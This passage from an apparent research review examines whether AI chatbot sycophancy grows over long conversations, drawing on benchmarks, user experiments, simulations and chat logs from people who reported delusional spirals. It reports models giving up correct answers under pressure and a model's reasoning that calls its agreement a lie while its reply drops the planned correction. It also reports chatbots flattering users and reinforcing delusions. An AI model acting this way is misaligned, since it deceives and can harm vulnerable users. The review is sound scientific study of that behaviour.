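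These causes usually occur together, because a longer conversation tends to contain more pressure, more agreement and more information about the user. Sycophancy amplification is an in-context consistency effect in the strict sense only if the model's earlier agreement causes it.

Consistency can also reduce sycophancy. If the assistant has already given a correct answer, a tendency to stay consistent should help it resist a user who disagrees. Many sycophancy experiments begin with a correct answer, so their results reflect the opposing effects of consistency and user pressure.

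### Two weeks of real use

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent it about 90 messages each. The researchers then put each student's history into the context of five models and asked for advice on ten personal dilemmas, adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

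They also replaced the conversation with a *memory profile*, a set of details about the user that a model had extracted from the conversation. Many commercial chatbots store something similar. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no context, and how many percentage points that rate changed with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With the real conversation | With the memory profile |
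|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Strictly, these changes are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but neither gender nor politics made a significant difference.

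The largest increases came from the profiles, which describe the user instead of reproducing the assistant's replies, so the models can't have been copying their own earlier agreement. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the conversation. How well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it sided with them.

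Synthetic conversations of the same length, about facts and writing tasks, raised sycophancy in Llama, GPT-4.1 Mini (by 5 points) and Gemini (by 9). These conversations contained no details about the students, so their length may have caused the increase, but seeing an assistant do whatever the user asked could also have contributed. Llama's figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to exclude the cases where it answered with nonsense, which happened after 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones.

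Inferences about the user mattered more for politics. Jain and colleagues call it *perspective sycophancy* when a model's explanations excessively mirror the user's point of view. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversation did not significantly change the ratings on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the ratings were a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing.

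None of this measures the effect of a model's own earlier agreement, partly because GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies that the other four models read.

### Twenty-five turns of pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to repeated pressure. Another model plays a user who is sure of something false and answers each correction with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user believes that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12.

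The researchers used 100 questions based on a false fact and 100 based on a stereotype. Another model scored each reply from 4 to 0 on how firmly it held to the correct position. A score of 0, which they call a *collapse*, means the reply stated the false belief as a general truth. The conversation ended after a collapse. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn.

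| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations in which it couldn't give the right answer to begin with.

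Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is clearly right. But a cumulative rate can only go up. If a model had a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn, 23% of conversations would collapse within 5 turns and 72% within 25, although the model never became more willing to agree. A better test of amplification is the chance of giving in at each turn among conversations that have not yet collapsed. The published rates for false facts, added up over the four models, give these figures:

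| Turns | Conversations still holding at the start | Collapsed during these turns | Average chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 381 | 149 | 12% |
| 6–10 | 232 | 108 | 12% |
| 11–15 | 124 | 28 | 5% |
| 16–20 | 96 | 13 | 3% |
| 21–25 | 83 | 11 | 3% |

The chance that a model gives in on a given turn doesn't rise, and it falls sharply after turn 10. On stereotypes, it falls from about 5% per turn to about 1%. Pressure could still have a cumulative effect, because the easiest cases give in first, leaving the questions and models for which giving in is least likely. This sorting could hide a rising risk within each conversation, as in Heckman's urn example.

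The type of pressure also matters. DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 was 50% with the adaptive user and 20% with a fixed script. The score dropped after 44.3% of emotional appeals, 20.0% of appeals to logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals in conversations where the model was already giving in.

In the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so in those cases the models had not lost the right answer over 25 turns of argument. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note did not appear in the reply. Reasoning did not protect the small Olmo 3 models either. The version trained to reason collapsed on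 62% of the stereotype questions, compared with 44% for the ordinary chat version.

Each conversation stops at the first collapse, so the test can't show whether agreeing once makes a model more likely to agree again. It does provide some evidence about smaller concessions. If each one made the next more likely, a falling score should predict a collapse, but Tang and colleagues found it did not reliably do so.

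### Separating sycophancy from sympathy

Few users argue about one topic for 25 turns. More often, they describe a problem, show that they are upset, and hint at the answer they want. In these conversations, a test that penalises any sign of sympathy will overstate sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply would firmly say that the earth is round and also acknowledge the humiliation.

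They scored these two skills separately in 500 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models they tested were sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 27.4%. The most common failure was giving up a sound position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. Every model changed its position whenever the user supplied evidence that justified a change.

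The rates describe unusually difficult conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed one and failed the other, they kept the one it failed.

One paper reports that sycophancy builds over turns, since 94% of the failures quoted by the judging model came after the first reply. Even if failures were spread evenly over the five replies, however, 80% would come after the first. The scenarios also introduce pressure gradually, so a model has less reason to give in at the start. Scenarios with higher stakes and more persistent users produced hardly any more failures than mild ones. Persistence may therefore matter less than expected, or the higher stakes may have made models more careful and offset its effect.

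Instructions can reduce this kind of sycophancy, but they can also make a model handle users' feelings worse. When models were instructed to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%, but Gemini mishandled the user's feelings in 41.8% of the scenarios that tested this, up from 5.5%. A prompt for both accuracy and warmth lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9% without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

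### One challenge after a correct answer

Two experiments from August 2026 compared putting a false claim in the user's first message with putting the same claim in a reply to the model's answer. They reached different results.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. When a simulated user made a false claim after the model had answered, they counted only trials in which the model's first answer was correct. Some simulated users also cited fake articles or guidelines.

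| Fake evidence | Claim in the first message | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Without fake evidence, sycophancy was more than four times as common when the user challenged an existing answer. The model had just given the right answer, so ignorance can't explain this. A consistency effect would have favoured keeping that answer, so in these trials any such effect was weaker than the effect of a single objection.

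Fake evidence made models more sycophantic when it came with the question, but less sycophantic when it came after the model's answer. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered can use its second round of reasoning to check the user's source. In the two models whose reasoning they analysed, sentences about the user's claim and evidence made up 24.1% of the reasoning when the evidence came after the answer, compared with 18.2% when it came with the question. Evidence given after the answer didn't always reduce sycophancy, though. With Qwen2.5-72B, one fake source raised it from 7.91% to 12.55%.

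The odds that the model would drop a correct answer to agree with the user were 2.62 times as high when the user was presented as a physician rather than a layperson. This effect depends on who the user appears to be and does not require a long conversation.

Models were much more likely to abandon their earlier answer when they spent more of their reasoning reviewing it. Sycophancy was below 2% when they spent little of their reasoning on this review, and about 77% when they spent more than 40%. Reviewing the answer may lead models to abandon it, or models already inclined to give in may look for faults in it.

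Islam and colleagues ran a similar comparison with questions about images, again using only questions each model could answer correctly without pressure. The user asserted a wrong answer either along with the question or after the model had replied. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Claim with the question | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
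| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

The average barely changed, from 39% to 37%, but the differences between subjects were clearer. When the challenge came after an answer, sycophancy in the models' reasoning fell on three of the four sets of questions (clock faces, mathematical figures and racial stereotypes). It rose only on the fourth, yes-or-no questions about pathology images, from 63.6% to 71.1% on average and from 76.4% to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

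Islam and colleagues suggest that a model's own output can gradually lead it to abandon a fine visual judgement, such as whether a tissue sample shows a disease. But they say the same of reading a clock, where sycophancy fell. The yes-or-no format may contribute to sycophancy, because when a model loses confidence in "yes", the only other answer is the user's.

In this experiment, the model's earlier reasoning stayed in the context along with its answer, which may have helped it resist. In a further test that supports this idea, the researchers took cases in which a model had given in to every form of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's false claim still in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to the mathematical problems but only 31.4% of those to the pathology questions. A model's own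 correct reasoning can therefore help it answer correctly under pressure, but much less reliably when the answer doesn't depend on a worked argument.

These opposite results don't support a general claim that a second turn increases sycophancy. The medical result also conflicts with an earlier benchmark, SycEval. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval used questions from the same medical collection but found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the first message.

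In both experiments, the second message asks the model to think again and also tells it what to conclude. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that separates a neutral request to reconsider from explicit pressure. Such a control would show how many answers change just because the model gets a second try. Further rounds of pressure may add to the effect. On multiple-choice questions, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports more sycophancy with several rounds than with one in all three models tested.

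### Conversations with Claude

Real conversations contain all four possible causes at once. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for advice about their own lives. A classifier model detected sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. One example of sycophancy is agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side.

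The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in those where the user did not. Part of this correlation could come from the scoring, because one of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position under challenge, and Claude can only fail that criterion when the user challenges it. People who push back may also bring harder or more emotional problems. On the other hand, users mostly push back when Claude has disagreed with them, so conversations with pushback probably began with less sycophancy than the others.

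Anthropic then tested newer models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model continued from partway through a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own. Anthropic says this is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

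Of these tests, this one comes closest to injecting a history of agreement, but it compares models rather than histories. To measure the effect of the earlier sycophantic replies, Anthropic would also have had to run Opus 4.7 on the same user messages with honest replies instead. Without that comparison, Anthropic's remark about consistency is an assumption behind the test rather than a result. The choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. If some of them were failures by Opus 4.6 itself, its score would be worse for that reason alone.

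An earlier version of the test gave much lower scores. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of older conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Those conversations were a broad sample, not chosen for sycophancy, so the figures are hard to compare with the later ones. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that encouraged it to push back, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive. In simulated conversations that each model conducted from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A consistency effect could explain why Opus 4.5 did badly when continuing from an older model's replies but well when it wrote all the replies itself, though the two tests also differed in their conversations and scoring.

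Later models have not improved in every related way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) asked it to state falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless, it was more willing to do so. Here the model is following an instruction, which differs from agreement with a user that builds up over a conversation.

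### Isolating the model's own agreement

Sycophancy amplification in the strict sense occurs when agreeing with a user on one subject makes a model more likely to agree on another. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites SycEval as showing that a model that has yielded to a user often keeps agreeing in later turns. If those turns concern the same claim, this may not show amplification, because the model may only be repeating its earlier answer or responding to the user's opinion, which is still in the context. The same limitation applies to the experiments by Nam and colleagues, in which injected answers reversed models' opinions.

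An experiment could test this by giving a model a history in which the user makes ten false claims on unrelated subjects. In one version the assistant accepts them all, and in the other it politely corrects them in replies of the same length. The user then makes a new false claim about something else. The user's messages would have to be identical in both versions and make sense after either reply. Pressure, length and the information the user provides would then be the same, so any difference in the model's answers to the new claim would come from the assistant's earlier replies.

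A third history, in which the user's ten claims are true and the assistant accepts them, would help show why agreement grows. If this history raised agreement with the new false claim as much as the sycophantic history did, the model would probably be copying its earlier pattern of agreeing. If only the sycophantic history had an effect, the model would seem to be treating its earlier replies as evidence that it is an assistant that puts agreement before accuracy.

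## When the user and the model reinforce each other

An injected history keeps the user's messages fixed, but a real user reads each reply before writing the next message. Suppose a user mentions a vague suspicion that a colleague is spying on them, and the assistant lists reasons why this could be true. The user becomes more certain and says so. This stronger statement is now in the context and gives the assistant more to agree with.

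This loop is a common explanation for *delusional spirals*, in which a user grows increasingly confident in a false belief over many conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. It also describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

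The explanation combines three claims: models become more agreeable as a chat goes on, agreeable models make users more certain of their views, and these two changes reinforce each other. The evidence for growing agreement is mixed. Long contexts made some models more sycophantic, but under repeated pressure the chance of a model giving in did not rise from turn to turn. Experiments on people can test whether agreement makes users more certain. Testing whether the two changes reinforce each other requires measuring both the user and the model over time.

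### A simulated user

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their confidence. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time and says that they are safe 40% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which points towards safety or danger.
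3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a fixed probability, π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and each fact has a 3/5 probability of pointing to the truth. Suppose the user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, says that they are, and hears a fact that points to danger. Such a fact has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and makes the user 60% sure. A second such fact raises this to 69% and a third to 77%. Once the user has heard 12 more facts for danger than for safety, they are over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues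 call it a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

The user does the arithmetic correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its facts. A user who is 90% sure of danger would expect an impartial chatbot to report a fact pointing to danger 58% of the time. A chatbot that is always sycophantic reports one 90% of the time because it supports whatever the user says, so much of what the user takes as evidence only reflects the user's own opinion.

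Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half of the users spiralled into the false belief, while the others became equally sure of the truth. The researchers also tested a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion and invented facts at random. It caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero, so responding to the user's opinion adds to the harm of false information.

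### True facts and informed users

Spirals became less common, but did not disappear, when the chatbot could report only true facts. It could still choose which of the two facts to mention. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports the claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The table shows how often a reply points to danger, calculated from the simulation's settings.

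| User's confidence in danger | Impartial chatbot | Always sycophantic, true facts only | Always sycophantic, may invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

When the model states only true facts, most of its replies point towards the truth until the user is about 71% sure of the false belief. Beyond that point, most replies support the false belief. A user who starts at 50% passes this point after hearing three more facts that suggest danger than facts that suggest safety, which can easily happen by chance.

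Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards because strong sycophancy is easy to detect. With an informed user, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals than one that could invent facts, probably because selective use of facts is harder to recognise.

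The effect on informed users must be small, however. To move a user from even odds to 99% confidence in a false claim, the replies must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a Bayesian with an accurate model of the chatbot, this can happen in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the values of π that the user considered possible beforehand. The high rates therefore depend on users who wrongly trust the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

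The simulation shows that a loop through the user can cause spirals, but it does not show that this happens in real life. It also does not model growth in sycophancy, since π is constant throughout a conversation. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so its earlier agreement has no direct effect on what it says next. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) credits Gallacher and others with adding a coupled feedback loop to this kind of model.

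### Does agreement make people surer?

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots endorsed the user's actions, and half disapproved. Afterwards, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

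In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply raised their ratings of how right they were by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply, instead of another person, made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

These differences show that people end up more confident after agreement than after disapproval, but not how much of the gap comes from agreement raising confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

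Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that made its choices without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version, with a gap of 59 points, weakened this effect but did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

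Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well. Some of this confidence was justified, because the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and discount it, much as the informed user does in the simulation. But their tasks were short and mostly impersonal, so the results may not apply to someone asking about their marriage or a theory they have spent weeks developing. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a study of 557 people, as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias when people try to discover a hidden rule.

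Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions, so making the model more sycophantic than usual did not make people significantly more confident. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version and 9.7% for the most sycophantic one. A version told to put accuracy first may sometimes introduce doubt that an ordinary one doesn't, though the evidence for this difference became borderline after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

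None of these experiments lasted long enough to observe a spiral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which ran for three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. This could contribute to a spiral by leaving fewer people to challenge a false belief, although the main outcomes measured relationships, not certainty.

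### Chat logs from people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. They found the users through journalists, the Human Line Project, and a survey seeking people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. They excluded logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the logs can show what happens in severe cases, but not how common such cases are or what sets them apart.

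A language model labelled every message and agreed moderately with human raters. It labelled 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. Sycophancy appeared in most chatbot messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). However, the definition of sycophancy included summarising what the user had said, which occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages and is also common in harmless conversations. Ascribing grand significance to users or their ideas is more clearly flattery, and chatbots did this in 37.5% of their messages.

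Those counts don't show who influenced whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same research team, addressed this using 390,447 messages from 19 users. The logs came from the same support group and from media contacts, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Mehta and colleagues labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Their statistical model predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse one. Each delusional message adds to these log-odds, and its influence fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. They used the model to estimate the strength and duration of four kinds of influence.

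| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most on average, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If this relationship is causal, it is an in-context consistency effect that matters more than the chatbot's immediate response to the user.

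The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is the most direct evidence that users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusions, because it follows both sides over time. But it shows only that a chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next. A shared cause, such as the subject of a conversation, could produce the same pattern, and the statistical model allows for differences between users but not between one user's conversations.

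The labelling could also exaggerate the influence of recent messages, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled. A message endorsing a delusion also doesn't show how firmly the user believes it.

Mehta and colleagues point out that encouraging delusions in an experiment would be unethical. Researchers could still study the loop with a harmless belief, such as which of two unfamiliar paintings is older. Users would report their confidence after every reply. For half of them, software would rewrite each message before the chatbot received it, so that it expressed the user's original level of confidence. If the loop increases confidence, the users whose messages weren't rewritten should end up more confident than the others.

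*DelusionEval* (2026) had current models continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The models still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. However, the user's messages are fixed, so this tests only the chatbot's side of the feedback loop.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured sycophancy in both the user and the model, among people who had not reported any harm. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries to talk to versions of Llama about their values, controversial subjects, their emotional wellbeing, or anything they liked. For the 505 participants who had conversations with at least three user messages, another model scored every turn for sycophancy. A user counted as sycophantic if they praised the assistant excessively, agreed without good reason or sought its approval.

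More sycophancy from the model predicted slightly more from the user at the next turn (coefficient 0.057), and more from the user predicted more from the model (0.151). The analysis controlled for each side's own previous score and for differences between conversations, which removes some of the shared causes that could affect the delusion study. Both links are positive, as a feedback loop requires, but their product is less than 0.01, so under 1% of a rise in the model's sycophancy would return to it through the user's response. A loop this weak would fade quickly, although it could be stronger in much longer conversations with people vulnerable to delusions. The scores also measure how users treat the assistant, not how sure they are of their beliefs.

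When GPT-4o played the users, the assistant became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message, the opposite of what happened with real users. Simulated users also praised and agreed with the assistant far more than real ones did. Tests such as SPINE and FIGS, in which a model plays the user, may therefore give inaccurate results about how sycophancy develops between a chatbot and a person.
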